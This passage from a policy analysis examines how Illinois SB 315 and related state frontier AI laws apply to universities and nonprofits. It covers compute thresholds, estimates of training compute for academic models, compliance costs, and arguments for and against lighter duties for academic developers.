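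SB 315's wording came mostly from SB 3312, a bill modeled on California's SB 53. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3312 on February 3, along with SB 3261, which has the same official synopsis as HB 4705. SB 3312 copied the California law so closely that a clause on incident reports, in the text from the Illinois General Assembly, still refers to reporting "to the State of California". On May 11, Edly-Allen replaced the whole of SB 315 with a revised version of SB 3312. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the final act's definitions closely track those in the California and New York laws.

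The exemption may have disappeared because California had none to copy. The exemption would also have relieved universities of less under SB 315 than under HB 4705, which would have prohibited large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. SB 315 has no findings explaining its choices, and it is unclear whether legislators discussed universities.

### The word "researching"

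The May rewrite did make one concession to research. In California and New York, giving a third party access to a model does not count as deploying it if the primary purpose is "developing or evaluating" the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) used the phrase "researching, developing, or evaluating" instead, and the act kept "researching". SB 3312 and HB 4705 both had the shorter phrase, so the addition was probably deliberate.

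Suppose the University of Chicago trained a frontier model and gave the weights to a group at Northwestern to study how the model stores facts. The group would not be improving the model or judging whether it is safe. Under the California wording, Chicago might have to publish a transparency report before sharing the weights, but under the Illinois wording it clearly would not.

As in California, Chicago would be deploying the model if it gave the same weights to chemists looking for new catalysts, because the added word covers only researching "the frontier model". In the social sciences, a psychologist who tests whether the model shares human biases is researching the model, but one who uses it to sort interview transcripts is not.

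Posting the weights for anyone to download would still count as deployment. A research-only license would help a little more than it does in California, but only if it limited users to working on the model itself.

Companies can also use the exception, which may be its main value to academics, who mostly study models that companies have trained. A large company could give an unreleased model to a university lab without first publishing a report and risk summaries, but the act doesn't require it to share the model. Incident reporting still applies under the exception, so the University of Chicago would have to tell the state if someone stole its model's weights from Northwestern's servers and people were hurt as a result.

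### What a private university would owe

The University of Chicago's revenue, including its hospitals, is far above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer once it began training a frontier model. If it planned to start on July 1, 2028, it would first have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, as in New York, but it would have to renew the statement every year instead of every two.

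The fee goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. Capitol News Illinois describes the fees as proportional, but the act, like New York's, does not specify what they should be proportional to. Developers must also cover any deficit from earlier years, so Chicago might help pay for a shortfall from before it had a model.

The audit requirement would apply next. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For Chicago, that would be September 29, 2028. The training run would take nine or ten months with 10,000 H100 chips, so the university would need an auditor well before it had a finished model.

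The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. The auditor does not have to test the model, but must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement these rules and given them enough authority. This requirement fits a company better than a university, where the professor who leads a project usually decides how to run it. Chicago would probably have to give an administrator some power over the professor's training and release decisions.

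Finding an auditor could take some work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so Chicago would have to check whether its endowment held a stake in the firm, directly or through an outside fund. It could pay the auditor a normal fee that did not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the required expertise. The May version of SB 315 would have started audits in 2027.

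The auditor could see unredacted documents, though Chicago could keep them on campus and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the university would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would have to keep the full report while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. If Chicago had released the weights, other people might keep using copies indefinitely, so it is hard to say when the retention period would end.

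It is also unclear when the audits would stop. A three-year grant might pay for training a model but leave the university paying for yearly audits after the money ran out. Chicago could argue that it stopped being a frontier developer when training ended, because Illinois defines the term as a person who "trains" a frontier model, while California says "has trained". But developers must provide a transparency report when they release a model, which is normally after training, so this reading would make that duty almost meaningless.

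The definition could also cause trouble for fine-tuning. The May version kept California's phrase "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a lab must itself use more than 10^26 operations. The final act instead covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of that term, and those specifications count the original training run. The better reading is still that the lab's own computing must exceed the threshold. If a court disagreed, a cheap experiment on a company's open-weight model could oblige Chicago to register and hire an auditor, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended.

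The University of Chicago also controls the limited liability company that runs Argonne National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy. The act's list of "persons" includes limited liability companies, so training a frontier model at Argonne might make that company a large frontier developer, with the university's revenue counted toward the total. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Illinois's has no such clause, although it lets developers redact documents for national security or to comply with federal law. Argonne might still be exempt from the duties, because the US Constitution limits states' power to regulate the federal government's work.

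### Smaller nonprofits and public universities

A Chicago nonprofit with $40 million in revenue that trained the same model would have only the basic duties of a frontier developer, such as reporting incidents. If it ignored these duties, the attorney general could not seek penalties under section 25, which applies only to large frontier developers.

The separate fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register is less carefully worded. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but the act never defines "large frontier model". The fine probably does not apply to the nonprofit, because the disclosure must be one "required by this Section", and only large developers have to file one.

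SB 315 amends the state's Whistleblower Act to prohibit employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses a violation in good faith. It protects all employees, whereas California's law protects only those who work on safety risks. A nonprofit that punished an employee for speaking up would therefore face more legal risk in Illinois. A programmer in an academic lab with no safety team would also be protected there, provided the lab's institution was subject to the act.

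SB 315 probably does not cover the University of Illinois. SB 3312 and HB 4705 left "person" undefined, but the May rewrite added the definition that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The university's trustees are legally a corporation, however, so its exclusion is in doubt, as it is for SUNY. If the definition does exclude public universities, a lab in Urbana-Champaign would have no duties for a project that would require a yearly audit at the University of Chicago.

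### Illinois bills that did not pass

| Bill | Developers covered | Academic exemption | Sharing that is not deployment | Public computing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506, as amended in April 2025 | At least $5 million of computing on one model and $100 million in 12 months | No | For developing or evaluating a model | No |
| HB 4705 | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | For developing or evaluating the model | No |
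| SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Over 10^26 operations | No | For developing or evaluating the model | Yes |
| SB 3444 | Over 10^26 operations, or over $100 million of computing | No | Not defined | No |
| SB 315 (enacted) | Over 10^26 operations | No | For researching, developing or evaluating the model | No |

HB 3506 was Didech's first attempt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) had no academic clause, but its spending tests would have excluded any university that used less than $100 million worth of computing in a year. Like SB 1047, it valued donated chips at market prices. The $100 million test covered only the previous 12 months, so a university that trained one very expensive model and then stopped would no longer have been a large developer a year later, and its audits would have ended. SB 315 has no equally clear way for a university to stop being covered.

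The amendment's findings also praised large developers' efforts to help AI safety and security researchers, though the amendment did not require such efforts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025) shows that the bill returned to the House Rules Committee on April 11, three days after Didech filed the amendment. HB 4705 returned to the same committee on March 27, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026).

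Under Illinois SB 3444, Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for a disaster such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined "developer" as any "person or organization" that had trained a frontier model, so a small nonprofit could have had the same protection as OpenAI. The University of Illinois probably could have too, since the bill did not limit "organization" to private bodies.

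An academic exemption from a law like this would have hurt universities by removing their protection from liability. The bill's threshold would already have excluded most of them. A lab that trained a model with 10^25 operations for $15 million would have remained liable as usual, while the companies with the most powerful models could have avoided that liability. However, the bill did not require a frontier model to be general-purpose, so a university that trained a large enough weather model would have qualified for the protection.

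SB 3444 also waived the paperwork for a model that the developer expected to be no more capable or risky than one it had already evaluated. This resembles SB 1047's abandoned limited duty exemption but would have been less useful to academics, because the exemption only counted the developer's own evaluations. A university that rebuilt a company's well-tested model could not have relied on the company's evaluation. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) was on February 18, when the bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media subcommittee.

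SB 3312 and HB 4799 would have given researchers computing power through ILCompute, a public cluster to be based at the University of Illinois if possible. Both bills proposed a consortium to plan it. HB 4799, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, repeats most of California's plan for CalCompute, including the condition that the legislature fund it first. In SB 3312, four of the consortium's 16 seats were for people from the University of Illinois, other academic research institutions and national laboratories. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Rules Committee on February 6 and no further. SB 3312 went back to the Senate Assignments Committee on May 22, after its main provisions, but not the cluster, had moved to SB 315.

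Both bills also directed the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and take account of input from academics, as California's law does. SB 315 dropped the mention of academics and only calls for the emergency management agency to include any recommended changes in a yearly report, starting by January 2029.

### Other states

New York is still the only state to have enacted an academic exemption from a frontier AI law. Legislators in other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have proposed frontier bills. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill on transparency and whistleblower protections for frontier models. None of these other states had passed a comprehensive frontier law by July 2026, since Davis Wright Tremaine counts Illinois as the third state to do so.

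Whether an Illinois bill had an academic exemption depended heavily on which state's text its drafters had copied. Other states that borrow from these laws could end up with or without an exemption for the same reason, perhaps without anyone considering whether universities need one.

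## Whether universities and nonprofits train models large enough to be covered

Universities have had little need for an exemption so far because the models they train are too small for these laws to cover. Four of the largest recent language models from universities and nonprofits used between 1% and 6% of the frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations. That gap could narrow as computing gets cheaper and New York builds a much bigger cluster. But companies have learned to train very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and if universities learn to do the same, their best models could stay outside the laws indefinitely.

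### Compute estimates for four models

The estimate used earlier counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Two come from processing the token, when the software multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. About four more come from working out how to correct the network, because the software must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the signals between layers.

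The larger of the Allen Institute's two Olmo 3 models has 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens and then on about 300 billion more in two shorter stages. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or about a ninetieth of the threshold.

Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with three other "fully open" projects, which publish their training data as well as the weights. Marin comes from Stanford, and Apertus from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. K2-V2 comes from LLM360, a project led by a university in Abu Dhabi. The same formula gives these estimates:

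| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1% |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | About 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2% |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | About 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3% |

Only a very large error in the token counts would change the result. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 238 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 16 times as many as Apertus was trained on.

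The formula leaves out some computation, including reinforcement learning after the main training, which Illinois counts toward the threshold. For Olmo 3, the hardware limits how much the formula could have missed. The team had 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Even if every chip had run at its theoretical maximum of about 990 trillion operations per second the whole time, the total would have been under 5% of the threshold. The team later trained the model further and released it as Olmo 3.1, but that extra training would have needed about 20 times as much computation as everything before it to reach 10^26 operations.

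Many companies' open-weight models are also far below the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 32B, which has about as many parameters as Olmo 3, on roughly six times as many tokens, so it probably used 6% or 7% of 10^26 operations. Ettinger and colleagues also cite a training cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 4% of the operations needed to reach the threshold.

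The Allen Institute is preparing to train larger models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software that can handle models in the trillion-parameter range and will support the next generation of Olmo. These will be mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so the total parameter count can be misleading. If the next Olmo had 1 trillion parameters, used 50 billion of them for each token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Apertus took.

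Much academic research doesn't require large models. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute (Ai2) released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Researchers can use them to study how abilities change with model size and during training. Such studies require several comparable models and copies saved at each stage of training. Even the largest Olmicro model would have to be trained on more than 6,000 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

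### How long Empire AI would need

New York exempts Empire AI by name, so Empire AI's computers are an obvious test of whether academic institutions could train a frontier model. Its current system, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). Governor Hochul called Beta the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country.

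University at Albany's *Empire AI Beta* lists 288 Nvidia B200 chips. Each has a theoretical maximum of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of the maximum, which would be 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. At that rate:

- 288 chips × 10^15 = 2.88 × 10^17 operations per second
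- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^17) = 3.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 11 years

The consortium's comparison is more favorable. UBNow reports that Beta has 11 times the training capacity of the first system, Alpha. Columbia University's *Empire AI* says Alpha began with 13 nodes of eight H100s, or 104 chips. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second and Beta is 11 times as fast as Alpha, Beta would need about seven years. RPI's *Empire AI* lists a larger Alpha, with 192 chips. If Beta is 11 times as fast as that version, it would need just under four years. The 11-fold figure may assume lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster but harder to use for training. The University at Albany gives a lower multiple of up to seven.

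All these estimates are for one project using the whole machine, but more than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened. If the consortium gave it to a single team for three months, the team could perform about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as training Olmo 3 took. New York's universities can therefore use Beta to train a model like Olmo 3, but training a frontier model would take longer than the chips are likely to remain worth running.

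The next system, Gamma, could change this. The consortium expects to finish the building by the end of 2027, and Columbia University expects the full system in the first half of 2028. If Empire AI spent its entire $500 million budget on equipment at Beta's price per chip, it would have about 3,600 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in under 11 months. Some of the budget must pay for the building and the earlier systems, but chips bought in 2028 should provide more computing power per dollar. Gamma could therefore probably train a frontier model if the consortium gave one project most of the machine for about a year, but it would have to turn away hundreds of other researchers.

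Alps, a national supercomputer in Switzerland, is already roughly this size, with more than 10,000 chips that are about as fast as H100s. It could reach the threshold in nine or ten months if it ran nothing else. The Apertus team used only part of it, and public supercomputers have many other users, such as climate scientists.

### The cost of reaching the threshold

At the H100 speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. A real project would probably cost more, judging by Olmo 3's training. Its main training stage took about 977,000 chip-hours, including time lost to crashes, and each chip averaged roughly 300 trillion useful operations per second over that time. At that speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $185 million.

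Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole 56-day project cost $2.75 million, also at $2 an hour. That figure includes nine days of further training and repeated runs to find good settings. If every stage grew in proportion, a similar project at the threshold would cost almost $250 million.

Newer chips need fewer hours. B200s each performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $111 million at $4 an hour.

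A university would find it very hard to spend between $100 million and $250 million on one model, but a few non-commercial developers have budgets of about this size. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an open-model project led by the Allen Institute. The project also has to pay for staff, data and many experiments, so it is unlikely to spend the money on a single training run. But a nonprofit with one large donor could afford to train a frontier model today.

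### Mozilla's prediction

In August 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) warned Senator Wiener that developers, "including startups, researchers, and academic institutions", would probably pass the bill's threshold "in a short time". They expected rapid advances in computing to make the thresholds obsolete quickly and wanted regulators to update them regularly. EleutherAI is itself a nonprofit research lab that trains open models, so it had some firsthand knowledge of what such labs could afford.

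More than two years later, the prediction looks wrong for academic institutions. Apertus, the largest of the four models above, is still a factor of 16 below 10^26 operations. The prediction was also a poor argument against SB 1047, because the bill would not have covered a university that passed 10^26 operations but spent less than the bill's cost threshold. The prediction matters more for the enacted laws, which have no cost threshold.

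It was more accurate about companies. Under the projections Crowell & Moring cited, models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be fairly common by 2030, and most would presumably be commercial. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 to industry, up from about 60% in 2023, and industry's share of the largest models is probably higher.

Those projections are uncertain because most companies keep their training compute secret, so forecasters have to estimate it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If forecasters have made the same mistake about other companies, fewer models are above the threshold than they think, and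 the count may reach the projected levels later than forecast.

When a university will pass 10^26 depends on how fast academic training runs grow. If the largest non-commercial run doubled every year after Apertus came out in September 2025, it would reach the threshold in late 2029, or in late 2027 if it grew fourfold a year. Gamma's schedule falls between these dates. But growth has not been steady. The Allen Institute's Olmo 2 32B, from early 2025, had as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B and trained on about as many tokens, so the institute's largest model did not grow between the two generations.

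### More capable models below the threshold

Olmo 3 nevertheless performed far better than Olmo 2. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 0.9% for Olmo 2 32B and 78.1% for the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1. Apertus scored 0.1%, although it used nearly six times Olmo 3's training compute by the estimates above. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus, because its developers designed it to cover a very large number of languages and did not train it to reason at length before answering. Still, the scores show that training compute can be a poor measure of a model's capabilities.

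Much of this improvement came from better training methods. Mozilla and its co-signers were thinking of advances in computing, which help universities reach 10^26 operations. Better methods instead reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability, so a university can build a more capable model without getting closer to the threshold.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes his remark that many used "considerably less" and notes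 that Anthropic later confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the statement doesn't cover all models and that Anthropic's largest may well be above the threshold.

Kaplan's data also show that developers can make a model more capable after the main training stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital. A university could pursue such gains without a much larger cluster, although reinforcement learning also requires computing power.

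*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in January 2027 and 2.8 × 10^24 in January 2028, less than half of what Apertus used. By around July 2028, a training run the size of Olmo 3's would be enough to match it.

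Universities may not keep up with that pace. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. University models are nearer the upper end of that range, but they could still gain less than Anthropic's. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret. If academic efficiency improved only threefold a year, a run the size of Apertus's would match the January 2026 model in mid-2028, and one the size of Olmo 3's would match it in early 2030.

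These delays are short compared with how long a statute usually lasts. If Columbia had methods as good as Anthropic's and spent $42 million on 3 × 10^25 operations, at the H100 price and speed used above, it might produce a model as capable as some of the 2026 Claude models. That model would be below the RAISE Act's threshold, so the Act would require nothing of Columbia for it, even if Columbia sold access. New York's academic exemption would make no difference. Stanford and the University of Chicago could do the same in states that have no exemption.

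### If the threshold fell to 10^25

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers since June 2026. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside regulation. He accepted that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believed its training was more efficient.

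None of the four non-commercial models would reach a threshold of 10^25 either, but Apertus would be at 63% of it and K2-V2 at 50%. A slightly larger successor to either model could cross it. The computing for a training run of that size would cost about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, which a rich university or a well-funded nonprofit could afford. Empire AI's Beta could complete the run in 13 months by the chip-count estimate, and Gamma could complete it much faster.

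According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected to the lower threshold in October 2026. He said that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups far smaller than the leading companies. On computing cost alone, it would also eventually cover some universities. The number of universities with duties would depend on whether the lower threshold came with the states' revenue test, which would probably exempt the Allen Institute but not Stanford or Columbia.

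With a threshold of 10^25, New York's exemption could start to matter within a few years, and so could the lack of one in California and Illinois. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, developers could offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in only about 15 months.

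## Arguments over lighter duties for university and nonprofit developers

If states lower the compute threshold, or if academic computers become powerful enough to reach it, legislators will have to decide whether universities and nonprofits should have lighter duties than companies. New York's legislators exempted universities without publishing their reasons. Most of the arguments about lighter duties come from wider debates about AI research and biosecurity rather than mainly from writing about state frontier laws.

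### Motive and scrutiny

Companies that delay releasing a model lose revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that worries about profit and competition push companies to cut back work that might slow the deployment of more powerful models. The academics who supported SB 1047 similarly said that commercial pressure rewards companies that cut corners. A professor with a grant can leave a model unreleased for a year without losing revenue or customers. On this view, a law meant to counteract commercial pressure is less necessary at a university.

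But academics compete to publish first. Academic developers produce most AI models trained on biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) write that academic and commercial incentives both push developers to publish as soon as possible, which leaves little capacity for safeguards. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models that found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5%. Most of these models pose no substantial risk, so this doesn't prove that academics are careless, but it gives little support to the idea that developers become cautious without commercial pressure.

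Another argument for trusting academics is that they publish their work, so other people can check it. Anyone can look for flaws in a model whose weights, code and training data are public, while outsiders know little about a company's closed model beyond what the company tells them.

However, most of this checking happens after release. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, released the weights of its DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025. The peer-reviewed paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), appeared in *Nature* over a year later. If the reviewers had found a serious danger, they could have asked for changes to the paper, but not to the copies of the model people had already downloaded. According to Hanke and colleagues, many biological models are released without peer review.

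### Compliance costs

A safety framework takes roughly as long to write at a university as at Google. Google can recover the cost from its customers, but a lab on a fixed grant has to pay it from its research budget. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara raised this kind of concern when he warned that SB 1047 would divert money from research and teaching.

Few people have tried to estimate the cost of compliance. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act, then still a bill, and estimate how many hours a frontier model company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These figures are weak. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, which used the same method on other rules, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable".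 The version of the bill that Rinehart describes also required regular audits and five years of record-keeping, while the act in force from January does not require audits.

The figures still give a sense of scale. If an hour of staff time costs $100, the first year would cost between $107,000 and $281,000. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the prices used earlier, and the upper estimate would add 0.2%. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of California's law, puts the cost of such a run in the high tens of millions of dollars, which would still keep the share below 1%. For the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 project, which cost $2.75 million, the share would be 4% to 10%, enough to hurt a lab of that size, but Olmo 3 is far too small for these laws to cover.

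Compliance costs are therefore a good reason not to set the threshold too low, but they are a weak argument for exempting a university that can afford a frontier training run. The argument for an exemption is stronger when a lab gets its computing free, for example through donated chips, because it might train a frontier model and have no money to pay anyone to handle compliance, particularly after its grant ends.

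### Whether outside researchers need to train frontier models

Independent researchers may have to train large models themselves to find out how those models become dangerous. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems. For example, a company might say that removing certain training data keeps a large model from learning a dangerous skill. An outside group could test this on a small model, but the result might not hold for a large one.

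Very few academics could run the larger experiment. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI identified no notable AI models from academia in 2024. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100 chips would take about 2,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

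These figures are a better argument for public computing projects such as CalCompute than for an exemption. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a planned national AI resource.

Academics also do a great deal of research without training at this scale. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on foundation models from 611 academic institutions, compared with 1,425 from 163 industry institutions. These counts suggest that most academic work on these models would continue whether or not universities were exempt, though they don't show whether academics can study the questions that matter most for safety. Much of this academic work depends on open-weight models from companies, which an exemption for universities would not protect.

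### Academic freedom

In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), Justice Felix Frankfurter endorsed "the four essential freedoms" of a university: to decide who may teach, what they teach, how they teach it, and which students to admit. The American Association of University Professors quoted him in a July 2026 article warning that governments can use grants, tax breaks and regulatory enforcement as leverage over universities.

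The same concern could apply to frontier AI laws, although the article was not about AI. In Illinois, for example, an administration hostile to a private university could use a dispute over its registration to delay a frontier training run.

None of the three laws lets a regulator choose which questions researchers study or which findings they publish. Universities already follow safety rules for radioactive material and dangerous pathogens, and few professors consider those rules an attack on academic freedom. A duty to report accidents is similar. A rule restricting the publication of model weights would be harder to defend, because many researchers regard the weights as part of their results and other scientists need them to repeat the work.

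### The model's danger and its release

The main argument against lighter duties is that a model can do the same harm whoever trained it. The AI Alliance made this argument against New York's exemption, although it opposed the whole bill. Hanke and colleagues, who support more oversight, reach a similar conclusion about biological models and want the same risk reviews for academic and commercial developers.

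How a developer releases a model also matters, and universities may be riskier than companies in this respect. Companies often keep their best models behind a paid interface, where they can monitor use, block customers and add safeguards later. Academics tend to publish the weights so that others can build on their work. Hanke and colleagues point out that nobody can recall those weights or see how people use them. Users can also train the model further to improve abilities its developer tried to leave out.

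Defenders of lighter duties can reply that academic models are usually behind the best commercial ones. If a company has already published the weights of a stronger model, a weaker one from Cornell adds little danger. This is a good answer for general-purpose language models, at least for now, but not in fields where academics and nonprofits are ahead. For example, the nonprofit Arc Institute described Evo 2 as the largest AI model in biology when it released the model.

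### University security

Companies may also protect unreleased weights better than universities can. A campus network has thousands of students, visitors and personal devices on it, and research groups often manage their own servers.

British universities often report cyber breaches. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 98% of the 49 higher education institutions surveyed reported a breach, up from 91% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: Education Sector Faces Surge in Cyber Breaches...*. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, the figure for businesses was 43%, but most businesses are much smaller than a university. Large businesses are a fairer comparison, and 69% of them reported a breach in the latest survey, according to a summary, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. The survey counts attacks as well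 as successful break-ins, and the most common kind is phishing, in which criminals try to gain access by sending deceptive messages. The gap may therefore partly reflect how often criminals target universities.

Two recent attacks on American universities were more serious than phishing messages. In October 2026 the University of Illinois Chicago confirmed that hackers had stolen information from its College of Medicine, and it was investigating whether they had taken research data. *University of Illinois Chicago affected by ransomware attack on medical school* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group responsible claimed to have 344 gigabytes. A month later Vanderbilt University took systems offline after an attack. *Vanderbilt University Takes Systems Offline After Cyber Incident* (Coker, 2026) reports that a ransomware group claimed to have locked the university's databases and stolen sensitive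 data.

Neither report mentions model weights. A university could also train a frontier model on a commercial cloud or at a national laboratory, where security may be better than on campus. The evidence better supports requiring universities to protect their weights than claiming that they would lose them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights. The state laws make these measures part of the safety framework, which a small nonprofit doesn't have to write, even in California and Illinois. If a lab plans to publish its weights, theft matters only before publication.

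### Whether existing research oversight covers model training

Universities already have several bodies that review research. If these bodies examined large training runs, a state could exempt universities without leaving them unsupervised. But existing US oversight mostly covers other hazards:

| Oversight | What it is for | Does it review a new model's dangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards | Protecting people who take part in research, and their private data | No |
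| Biosafety committees | Laboratory work with engineered genetic material and hazardous organisms | Generally not |
| Federal policy on dangerous biological research | Creating or modifying agents such as viruses in dangerous ways | Not if the work is purely computational, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part |
| Federal research-security programs | Cybersecurity, foreign travel, export controls and staff training | No |

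An ethics board might review a training run that used patients' records, but only to protect the patients. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research's findings, which would include someone using a model to design a weapon. Some universities have added their own reviews. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, asks applicants for certain internal grants how they will reduce their project's risks to society. The review applies only to those grants, and no state law requires it.

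Biosafety committees have relevant expertise, but they mostly consider which organism researchers will use, whether staff are properly trained and how the laboratory will contain accidents. The National Academies held a workshop in April 2025 because policies written for laboratory work did not help people judge the risks of computational studies. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* found a similar gap in several African countries, where none of the rules it reviewed explicitly required scientists to disclose any use of AI to design an organism.

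The federal government could have closed this gap in July 2026, when it issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. It covers proposals to create such an agent from a computer design, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models, unless an entity of concern is involved. The White House science office will instead set up a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the policy as drawing a clear line between high-risk biology and purely technological work.

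That line makes sense for a scientist who designs a virus on a computer and then asks for money to make it, because reviewers will see the proposal before any laboratory work begins. It works less well for an open-weight model, which people can use without applying for a federal grant.

The policy does create a system that could review models. Universities that do potentially dangerous biological research with federal money must set up a review body with at least five experts. An independent federal body then reviews their proposals, usually within 90 days. Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous in the prohibited ways must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These rules are much stricter than those the state AI laws impose on small developers, but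 they currently apply only once someone plans to make or change a biological agent.

### Evo 2 as a test case

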